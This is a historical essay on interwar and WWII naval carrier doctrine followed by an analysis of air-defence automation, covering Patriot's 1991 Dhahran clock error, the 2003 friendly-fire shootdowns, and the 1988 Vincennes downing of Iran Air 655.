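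According to American Heritage, the umpires ruled that anti-aircraft fire had hit 45 of the raiders, and in their final report they doubted that carriers could attack Oahu without heavy losses if strong defending aircraft opposed them. That was a fair judgement about an alert defender, but the raid had completely surprised the defenders, as had the strike on Panama three years earlier. The umpires should have asked how to avoid another surprise. Their mistake was about protecting a base, so it is weak evidence that the Navy undervalued its own carriers. The Japanese seem to have paid more attention. In 1936 Japan's Navy War College circulated a study that recommended starting a war with a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor.

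Caution about carriers was also common among the people who knew them best. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, a qualified pilot who had run the Navy's aviation bureau, advised against using carriers for sustained attacks and stressed their limitations while they launched and recovered aircraft. Trent Hone explains that this advice made sense before radar, when a carrier's best protection was to stay hidden because one successful attack could put it out of action. Commanders kept carriers apart for the same reason, so that an enemy who found one would not find them all. The Navy installed radar on the Yorktown in 1940, and in early 1941 Vice Admiral William Halsey tried using it to direct defending fighters.

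### Three navies

A treaty shaped the carriers of all three navies. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their fleets. The American limits were 525,000 tons of battleships and similar ships and 135,000 tons of carriers (Russell 2021, *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*). The treaty halted new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Tangredi (2021), in *Sizing the Carriers*, finds it ironic that arms control set the US Navy on course for a fleet built around large, fast carriers.

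For a decade, then, American admirals could not have built new battleships instead of carriers even if they had wanted to. Congress was the tighter constraint on carriers. In 1928 the Navy Department asked for five new ones (U.S. Naval Institute, 1928), and Congress authorised one. The Navy did spend money rebuilding its old battleships, but Jones cites the naval historian Thomas Hone's view that it is too simple to say that battleships took the money from everything else.

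The US Navy's greatest advantage was having an office with a stake in aircraft, the Bureau of Aeronautics. Created in 1921 under Rear Admiral William Moffett, it controlled the design and purchase of naval aircraft and gave pilots a career that could lead to command. *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019) describes Moffett as an able politician who gladly accepted help from battleship admirals. Moffett told Congress that aircraft were most useful for scouting and for reporting where the battleships' shells fell, and mentioned raids second. Some historians suspect that he was hiding larger ambitions.

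Moffett also gave Reeves command of the Langley, the Navy's small experimental carrier, where officers thought 12 aircraft was about the safe limit. Reeves raised the number to at least 42 by reorganising work on the flight deck. In an exercise in 1928 the ship launched 35 aircraft in seven minutes. His methods became the basis for all American carrier operations. They mattered because a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air at once.

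Britain had started well ahead. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway* notes that the American and Japanese navies both relied on British trials for their early knowledge of carriers. But in 1918 the Royal Navy handed its 2,500 aircraft to the new Royal Air Force (RAF). After that, the Navy stated what aircraft it needed, and the RAF supplied them and trained the crews. A 1981 U.S. Naval Institute article argues that this stunted British naval aviation because few officers with flying experience reached high rank, so senior commanders underestimated aircraft. The government returned carrier aviation to the Navy shortly before the war, but the RAF kept control of aircraft research. In September 1939 the Royal Navy's front-line strike aircraft was the Swordfish, a slow biplane.

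By 1941 the US Navy had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of carrier, and the Royal Navy had one for every 1,430 tons, according to Will Edwards, a writer on American carrier doctrine. He credits the Bureau of Aeronautics, which insisted on aircraft designed for carriers. The comparison somewhat overstates the bureau's contribution, because Britain's newest carriers had heavy armour around their hangars to survive bombs and therefore carried fewer aircraft.

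Joseph Moretz, in a book on what British battleships did between the wars, argues that the Royal Navy kept them more because of experience at sea and assumptions about the next war than because of conservatism. Those assumptions were reasonable in Europe. In early 1938 Britain and France had six carriers and Germany and Italy had none, so the likely opponents at sea were surface ships. Bad weather and long winter nights in the North Atlantic also kept aircraft on deck. Defence in Depth's *The role of the capital ship in naval strategy* (2016) attributes the containment of Germany's surface fleet to battleships and carriers working together.

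The Admiralty's faith in anti-aircraft guns is much harder to defend. The minister who presented the 1937 naval budget told Parliament that these guns made the fleet the least attractive target an enemy could choose. The Navy already had reason to doubt this, because its gunners had failed to hit a radio-controlled target aircraft in front of King George V. The 1981 article attributes the loss of the Prince of Wales and the Repulse, which had no fighters to protect them, directly to this overconfidence.

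Japan came closest to the airmen's ideal. It launched the first air attack from the sea in 1914, against the German base at Qingdao in China, and commissioned the first ship designed and built as a carrier, according to Kowner's *Passing the Baton*. In its war in China from 1937, the navy learned to mass its aircraft and to keep its carriers together for protection. Before Pearl Harbor it put all its carriers under one command, the First Air Fleet, which could act with some independence from the battleships. The US Navy had nothing comparable until 1943.

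Yet Japan's senior admirals also went on planning for a decisive battle between battleships. The navy's training system produced small numbers of superb pilots and could not easily grow. Edwards writes that the carriers relied on surprise and movement for their safety and had no radar to direct their fighters. American aircraft caught and sank all four carriers in the Japanese striking force at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Edwards blames "Gun Club" officers for holding American carriers back, yet he concedes that they were right to say that massed carriers would be very vulnerable without a better defence.

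### Learning to use several carriers together

After Pearl Harbor, carriers became the US Navy's main offensive weapon because most of the battleships were out of action. Thomas Hone (2013) sets out in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II* to "erase a myth" that existing doctrine made the switch straightforward. Officers had little experience of running several carriers together, because for much of the interwar period the Navy had only two large ones and usually put them on opposite sides in exercises.

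The Navy suffered for this in 1942, losing the Lexington at the Battle of the Coral Sea in May and the Yorktown at Midway in June. Midway was a great victory, but Jones notes that the dive-bomber squadrons attacked separately, the torpedo squadrons flew without fighter protection and were nearly destroyed, and the timing of the decisive strike owed a good deal to luck. After the battle, King, by then head of the Navy, decided that carriers must operate singly until more escort ships arrived.

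The worst period came that autumn, when the carriers had to stay close to Guadalcanal to protect the Americans ashore. They operated alone or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and conflicting launch schedules, and the officers directing fighters by radio often failed to get them to the right place. A submarine sank the Wasp in September. At the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands in October, Japanese aircraft crippled the Hornet, which later sank, and badly damaged the Enterprise. The Enterprise's captain, Osborne Hardison, insisted that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

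Surface ships had the same trouble. Before the war the Navy had written detailed plans for fleet battles but left the planning for small forces to their commanders, who taught their methods to ships they knew. That worked while groups stayed together. In the night battles off Guadalcanal in November 1942, commanders led ships they did not know into action with no time to agree on a plan, and losses were severe.

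In April 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, appointed a board of three surface officers and one aviator to revise the fleet's cruising instructions. The board went well beyond its orders and produced a new manual, *Current Tactical Orders and Doctrine, U.S. Pacific Fleet*, known as PAC-10, which the fleet issued in June. It gave small forces standard formations and battle plans, which previously only the whole fleet had. It also adapted the existing code of numbers and letters, in which "1L", for example, meant a long-range fight on the same course as the enemy. Its stated purpose was to let ships trained under different commanders join at sea at short notice and fight without "exchanging a mass of special instructions". A carrier could now move from one group to another without learning new rules.

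New ships and equipment arrived at the same time. By early 1944 the Navy had grouped its fast carriers into Task Force 58 under Rear Admiral Marc Mitscher. Each ship had a combat information centre, a room where the crew combined radar and radio reports into one picture of the sky, and every fighter carried a device that identified it as friendly on radar. The carriers sailed in groups and coordinated their launches. Fighters cleared the sky of enemy aircraft at dawn, and bombers followed in successive waves to keep the attack continuous.

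Historians disagree about how this change came about. Jones finds no strong evidence that the Navy as an organisation responded quickly to the setbacks of early 1942. In his account, individual admirals wrote memos and argued for reforms, and the Navy's official bulletins on the autumn battles did not appear until March 1943. Trent Hone stresses continuity, since PAC-10 applied principles the Navy had practised for years, especially concentration and coordinated attack. In both accounts, new ships alone would not have been enough, and the two fit together fairly well if the principles were old but the Navy lacked instructions for applying them with carriers.

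### How obsolete was the battleship?

Task Force 58 always included battleships. The newest were fast enough to keep up with the carriers, and they protected them against enemy ships. During the raid on the Japanese base at Truk in February 1944, Admiral Raymond Spruance also sent two battleships and their escorts after a group of fleeing ships, and they destroyed four. For the invasion of the Marshall Islands a few weeks earlier, he had planned to pull all fifteen available battleships into a single line if the Japanese fleet came out to fight. Two years after Pearl Harbor, the Navy still expected that big guns might have to decide a major battle.

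James FitzSimonds of the US Naval War College built the strongest revisionist case on facts like these in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Military History*, which The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) describes. He argued that carrier aircraft could not reliably sink or even damage battleships at sea or in a defended port. Very few battleships were lost to carrier aircraft alone, all of them in 1944 and 1945, when the American advantage was enormous. Admirals on both sides could therefore have used their battleships more boldly.

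The Diplomat's reply agrees that in 1942 and 1943 carrier aircraft probably could not have sunk Japan's two biggest battleships, the Yamato and the Musashi, and that both navies should probably have used more battleships around Guadalcanal. But aircraft could damage a battleship enough for submarines or surface ships to finish it, as happened to the Bismarck, and carriers could find and hit an enemy far beyond the range of guns. Taranto also weakens FitzSimonds's argument, because the Italians were at war and had defended the harbour with guns, nets and balloons.

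The Diplomat also cites the end of battleship construction as evidence that battleships no longer mattered so much. The United States abandoned two unfinished ones at the end of the war, and its fleet of 25 shrank to four by the early 1960s. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the United States no longer had an enemy battle fleet to fight after 1945. The range of carrier aircraft is a better argument against the battleship, and it already applied in 1942, at least by day and in good weather.

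Other writers, by contrast, claim that the US Navy had chosen carriers before the war. Osprey Publishing's *The 1941 Pacific Fleet and Naval Aviation* says it had "already set its course to favor carriers" by 1941, and points out that King, a leading aviator, commanded the Atlantic Fleet. But Edwards counts only two American admirals who were career aviators then, and he does not include King, who learned to fly late. Mayer seems closer to the evidence in saying that by 1940 American naval leaders wanted a balanced fleet that favoured neither type of ship.

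The outcome was also far from settled in 1935, when nobody could have known how radar would develop. A textbook on naval tactics, quoted in Isegoria's *The phenomenal shift in tactics during World War II took almost everyone* (2026), suggests that radar was the largest swing factor. If it had guided heavy anti-aircraft guns better, ships might have shot down most attacking aircraft. If it had given worse early warning, carriers might have been too fragile to use.

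### Was it doctrinal lag?

The US Navy's reliance on battleships does not count as doctrinal lag, which first requires that a better method has been demonstrated. The exercises of 1929 and 1932 proved that carriers could surprise targets on land, and the Navy kept developing them for that and for fighting other carriers. But nobody had shown before 1941 that carriers could do a battleship's job, which included fighting at night and in bad weather. Sims's verdict of 1922 was a prediction, made roughly twenty years before there was evidence for it.

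The US Navy can be faulted more narrowly for being slow to give its carriers common rules for formations and fighter control. It had learned in battle during 1942 that they needed such rules, yet Jones finds no definitive guidance as late as the spring of 1943. Radar sets and escort ships took time to build, but the Navy could have written a manual without waiting for them. The delay lasted perhaps a year after Coral Sea and probably contributed to the losses around Guadalcanal, though better rules would not have saved the Wasp, which was sunk by a submarine.

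Britain's failure to develop modern carrier aircraft is a stronger case of neglect, since the American and Japanese navies had shown by the late 1930s what a navy could do with its own aircraft. The Admiralty could do little while the RAF controlled supply, so most of the blame falls on the governments that kept the arrangement. The harm is hard to measure, because the Swordfish did well against Italians and Germans who had no carrier fighters to oppose it. But the Admiralty itself believed that guns could protect ships without fighters, and that belief contributed to the loss of the two ships off Malaya.

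Japan's small supply of pilots held back the most advanced carrier force in the world, which does not fit the usual story of navies neglecting carriers for battleships. Jones attributes the shortage to a training system that was slow to change, although Japan also had less fuel and industry than the United States to train pilots on a large scale. When the Japanese carriers fought Task Force 58 in the Philippine Sea in June 1944, they had to send up many half-trained crews and lost hundreds of aircraft in two days.

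## How was air defence automated, and why did Patriot shoot down friendly aircraft?

In 1944, sailors on American carriers combined radar and radio reports by hand to direct fighters. Bombers and missiles soon became too fast for that method, so the United States gave more and more of the work to computers. By 2003, a Patriot battery could find, classify and attack a target with almost no human help. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that year because their computers reported missiles that did not exist and the Army had trained crews to trust the computers.

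### Why computers took over

The US Air Force answered the threat of Soviet nuclear bombers with SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network that began operating in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings by telephone line to more than 20 centres, where computers turned them into tracks on a screen and calculated the courses that fighters needed to fly. People could not do this work fast enough for a large raid, but operators still identified the tracks and chose which weapons to send.

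The Army turned to automation to coordinate its missile fire. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), anti-aircraft gunners used to throw up a "curtain of steel" with little coordination. Guided missiles were too expensive to use that way, so the Army wanted to fire only one or two at each bomber. It also had to avoid hitting the fighters that were chasing the same targets. It therefore had to divide the targets among many units, and from the late 1950s it used computers to help. One later system, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should attack which target, and could issue the commands itself if the operators let it.

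Safeguard, the Army's defence against nuclear missiles, was much more automated. A warhead from an intercontinental missile travels at roughly seven kilometres a second, so it covers 100 kilometres in about 14 seconds. Once a person had given permission to start, Safeguard's computer controlled the battle. Its only site, in North Dakota, operated for less than a year in 1975 and 1976.

### How long an operator has

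The time available for a decision depends heavily on the target. As a simplified example, suppose a battery's radar detects an object 100 kilometres away that is coming straight towards the battery. The crew wants to destroy the object at least 20 kilometres away, and their missile needs 20 seconds to fly that far.

- An aircraft at 500 miles an hour takes almost six minutes to cover the 80 kilometres in between. After subtracting the interceptor's flight, the crew has about five and a half minutes.
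- An aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour, about the fastest that Patriot's designers planned for, leaves the crew about 100 seconds.
- An Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile that flew at about 3,750 miles an hour, leaves 28 seconds. If the radar does not find it until it is 60 kilometres away, only four seconds remain.

The computer and the crew must share that time. A person can reasonably check an aircraft's identity in five minutes but can do little in four seconds. The case for automation is therefore very strong against ballistic missiles and much weaker against aircraft, and Patriot had to deal with both.

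### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van, a communications unit and about eight launchers. A battalion headquarters usually coordinates six batteries. An attack goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object. The computer tracks it and classifies it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile, using its speed, height and path.
2. The system sends a coded radio query to the object. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers automatically, called identification friend or foe (IFF).
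3. The crew in the van looks at the symbol on the screen and adds what the computer does not know, such as where friendly aircraft are flying and what other units have reported.
4. The crew checks the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom it may use force.
5. The missile launches once an operator authorises it (semi-automatic mode) or unless an operator stops it (automatic mode).
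6. While the missile is in flight, an operator can still abort it.

In semi-automatic mode, the attack waits for the crew to finish steps 3 and 4. In automatic mode it does not, so the crew has to complete those steps before the computer finishes calculating. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Semi-automatic mode is level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode is level six, where the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto.

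An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard. Hawley explains that Patriot got the mode because it was available and because a mostly automatic system might be useful in some Cold War battles.

In a nuclear attack, almost everything falling towards Safeguard would have been a warhead or a decoy, and a mistaken shot would have wasted only an interceptor. At lower altitudes, an aircraft coming in to land can have the same speed or angle of descent as a missile, and firing at it by mistake can kill the pilot.

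This is the brittleness that the early studies found. Patriot's computer sorted objects by fixed rules, which worked well when an object clearly fitted one category. When an object fitted the rules for the wrong category, the computer could not detect that anything was odd. Only the crew could, if it had the time and skill. But automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, so the crew had few ways to influence an attack other than stopping it. The Army's 1984 instruction not to use automatic mode was therefore sensible. The Army had no such experience with ballistic missiles, because Patriot gained a limited ability to attack them only with upgrades that began in 1988.

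### Dhahran, 1991: a tenth of a second

Patriot's first serious failure in war came on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud. The missile hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error.

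Patriot's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert the count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with 0011 repeating forever. The computer's registers, which held numbers during calculations, had only 24 bits, so it had to cut off the remaining digits.

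GAO's figures match a register with one bit for the sign and 23 for the fraction. Such a register can store only multiples of 1/8,388,608. One tenth is 838,860.8 of these units, so the computer stored 838,860 and lost 0.8 of a unit, or about 0.0000000954 seconds, at every tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and the error had grown to 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds.

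A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. After detecting one, Patriot calculated a region of sky, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The clock error moved the range gate away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
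| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last figure assumes that a Scud flies at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres. Army officials said that Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. The gate was therefore roughly 275 metres wide, and at either speed it had shifted by at least twice its width after 100 hours.

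The Army had the information to prevent this. Patriot's designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed put and ran for days. Israel recorded data from its own Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army's Patriot office released a software correction on 16 February, but did not work out how many hours of running would make the system useless. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so many hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have avoided the problem by restarting the system every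 few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

Putting a person in charge of firing would not have helped, because the crew could not authorise an attack on a missile the system was not tracking. The crew needed to know about a limit of the system, but nobody had told them about it.

### From 1991 to 2003

The Army nevertheless left the Gulf War convinced that Patriot had triumphed, though experts disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the Army's studies and their critics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and calls the public debate unprecedented. Crews also told stories of nearly shooting down friendly aircraft in automatic mode. But Patriot had hit no friendly aircraft, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode, which it had once told crews to avoid.

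*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, reports that Patriot units taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question. A series of trials had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified objects, but developers did not fully fix the fault, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

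Meanwhile the Army gave crews less training and experience. Its system for assigning staff tended to put newcomers in key positions, and training consisted largely of drilling routines until crews could perform them without thinking. Hawley argues that this made the crews brittle too, because they had learned to handle only the situations in the drills. The Army admitted in a 2003 briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had declined because it had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

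Hawley pressed his 1992 warning on the Army's developers and trainers without success, and it was published only after the shootdowns. In a related report written before them, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, Hawley (1994) warned that operators who only watch a computer lose track of the situation and then lose their skills, so they respond too slowly when something goes wrong. The Army paid for this work but sent copies only to the Defense Department's technical archive.

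The 1994 report confirms that Hawley was warning about the supervision of machines at the time, but only in general terms, and it also accepted that air defence needed automation. The Army's own specialists didn't repeat the warning. When Hawley later read their assessments of Patriot from the mid-1980s onwards, he found no discussion of whether crews could supervise the system effectively. He blamed the Army and also his own profession, because the profession's methods had not changed as the operator's job did.

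### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crew that shot down the British Tornado believed it was firing at one of these. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's summary of its findings describes a series of decisions, most of them made long before the crew fired.

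The planners who routed returning aircraft did not consider where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The programmers based the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, which made the criteria so broad that an aircraft descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought the programmers should have used much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

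The battery then went to war without its communications gear, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air battle. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, although its equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working.

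The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment worked when the ground crew tested it before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, the Tornado was following another Tornado down towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the target, got no answer, confirmed that it met the criteria, and fired. Their missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the target as its path changed.

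Accounts differ about how long the crew had. The board put it at a minute, Hawley's 2007 review at less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, at three minutes from the computer's classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The board's is the best supported, and a minute was long enough to wait a little but too short to investigate properly with poor communications. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

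The US military's investigators blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the failure mattered but named eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British explanation is more convincing because the IFF failure explains why the computer did not recognise the Tornado as friendly, but not why it classified an aircraft as a missile.

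### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Some units kept the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so that the computer could choose a target but could not fire. This added a safeguard, but it also meant that a routine order to return a launcher to "ready" would fire a missile if the computer had already chosen a target.

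On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he had named Patriot missiles among his main worries (UPI, 2003). Near Karbala in central Iraq, the Patriot system indicated an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired.

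Hawley says that no ballistic missile existed, and that interference between radar signals had created a false track. The new PAC-3 interceptor, which uses its own radar in the last part of its flight, searched for the missile, detected White's aircraft instead and destroyed it, killing him.

Other accounts differ on two points. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the official findings, quotes US Central Command, which ran the war, as saying that the headquarters staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". This suggests they meant to fire. Another report, reposted by the AI Incident Database, says that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile. This is plausible, since CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot screens as incoming missiles. Hawley had better access than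 the reporters, but he presents his account of what the staff knew as his own belief.

The disagreement affects who was to blame more than what went wrong, because in every account people accepted the computer's report of a missile. Central Command also says that two batteries reported the missile, which must have looked like confirmation. But if interference between radars caused the false track, it could have misled both batteries.

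Patriot also nearly caused a third loss. Its radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery without injuring anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The crew that shot down the Tornado had mistaken it for this kind of missile.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that in 30 days of war Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles that it needed to attack. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that time, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 batteries, the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error was bound to happen eventually.

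An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights, the enemy launches 12 missiles, and the computer detects all 12. Suppose also that it judges 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly and mistakes the other one in 10,000 for a missile. It then gives 12 true alarms and 4 false ones, so a quarter of its alarms are false.

The number of friendly aircraft makes the difference. Here the computer stays equally accurate, and only the traffic changes:

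| Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 0.004 | 0.03% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 40,000 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| 400,000 | 12 | 40 | 77% |

A crew could safely believe every alarm in the top row, which resembles the airspace Safeguard watched, but not in the third row, which resembles the airspace over Iraq. A test using only enemy missiles would not reveal the difference, because the computer would detect every missile in both cases.

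The real numbers follow a similar pattern. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two shootdowns were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. The comparison is rough, since many flights never came near a battery and a false track may have caused the second shootdown.

The example also shows why telling crews to be more sceptical is not enough. With three true alarms for every false one, a crew that cannot check anything may be right to fire each time, if a missile would kill more people than the aircraft carries. The crew needs a second source of information that does not share the computer's mistakes. If such a check caught nine out of ten false alarms and passed all the real ones, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 4 to 0.4, or about 3 per cent of the remaining alarms. Working IFF, a link to headquarters or an agreed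 safe route for returning aircraft could each provide this check, and the battery that hit the Tornado had none of them.

### Was automation necessary?

The best defence of the Army is that Patriot had to be automatic to stop ballistic missiles, and that it did stop them. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The attacking missiles caused no damage or deaths. The Board called the missile defence a substantial success, though it noted that the targets were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and, unlike them, did not break up in flight. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, so they wanted to destroy missiles high up, which left less time to decide. If the Army had insisted on manual control, many more people might have died than the three killed by friendly fire.

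Hawley accepts that this argument justifies having an automatic mode. But it does not explain most of what went wrong with the Tornado, which the crew shot down thinking it was an anti-radiation missile. Defending against ballistic missiles did not require the Army to use such broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, send the battery forward without its communications, or teach crews not to question the computer.

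The defence is stronger for the F/A-18 shootdown, since the system reported a ballistic missile and the staff had little time. But commanders had already decided that a second look was acceptable, and the shortcut they used to get one failed because it was easy to forget which mode the batteries were in. The Defense Science Board also pointed out that the Army had set up its largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but the actual attack was light, with nine missiles in 30 days. Crews could have used more human control most of the time and kept full automation ready for a large salvo.

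The Army's use of Patriot meets the test for premature delegation, because the Army had evidence from its own trials that the computer misclassified objects and had not prepared its crews to catch the errors. Hawley is the main source for what the Army thought and taught, but the British board reached similar conclusions about the criteria and training, and the Defense Science Board did so about the procedures.

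Taking control away from the machine is also risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's firing, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a request for permission would often take longer than a missile's flight. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the decision harmed nobody.

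### What changed, and what did not

The Defense Science Board recommended more human control, better links between air defence systems, protected corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4 IFF. It was "puzzled" that the military had never properly fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army replaced the improvised use of standby with a new setting called Weapon Safe. This setting prevents the system from attacking a target until an operator explicitly agrees. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire, added cases like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley says the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

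Training changed much less. The Army's board of inquiry had said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Yet when the Army tested new software in 2006, crews still made errors like those of 2003. Hawley's team then helped run a successful trial of more demanding training. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the new way of teaching. Around 2010 the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported that operating Patriot took more skill than Army training standards provided.

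Part of the reason was administrative. When a trial exposes a fault in the equipment, the Army requires the manager responsible to produce a plan to fix it before the equipment goes to units, but evaluators who find a fault in training can only report it to the commands that run training and cannot make them act. The personnel system also kept moving people out of Patriot crews before they had the several years of full-time work needed to become expert.

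In 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had still not lengthened training much. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when testers departed from the script and crews faced a situation they had not practised. The Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot.

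## Does leaving the decision to fire with a person prevent such errors?

Patriot's Weapon Safe setting and the Air Force's veto both rely on a person to catch the computer's errors. Past decisions to fire offer only weak evidence that a person will. Crews themselves launched the missiles that destroyed the Tornado, two airliners (in 1988 and 2020) and a US Navy jet (in 2024). The usual counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, but he had advantages those crews lacked.

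### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

That morning the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, ordered his crew to fire two missiles at what he believed was an attacking F-14 fighter. The missiles killed everyone on the airliner.

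The Vincennes had Aegis, a system that combines a ship's radar, computers and missile controls. Aegis recorded the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew told Rogers something different. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, at first gave the public a version close to the crew's. Rear Admiral William Fogarty then led the official inquiry, which had the ship's recorded data. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts:

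| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 miles an hour | 400 to 475 miles an hour |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Fogarty attributed the gap mainly to the crew's state of mind. An operator thought he had received an identification signal of a type that Iranian F-14s used. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment reading signals from the airfield after the airliner had moved on. After the crew heard "F-14", some of them interpreted later readings to fit that identification, and Fogarty's team thought stress had led them to unconsciously distort what they reported.

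The crew did try to check. A sailor looked in an airline timetable but missed the flight, which had also left late. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. The crew broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and took the lack of reply as a sign of hostility. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

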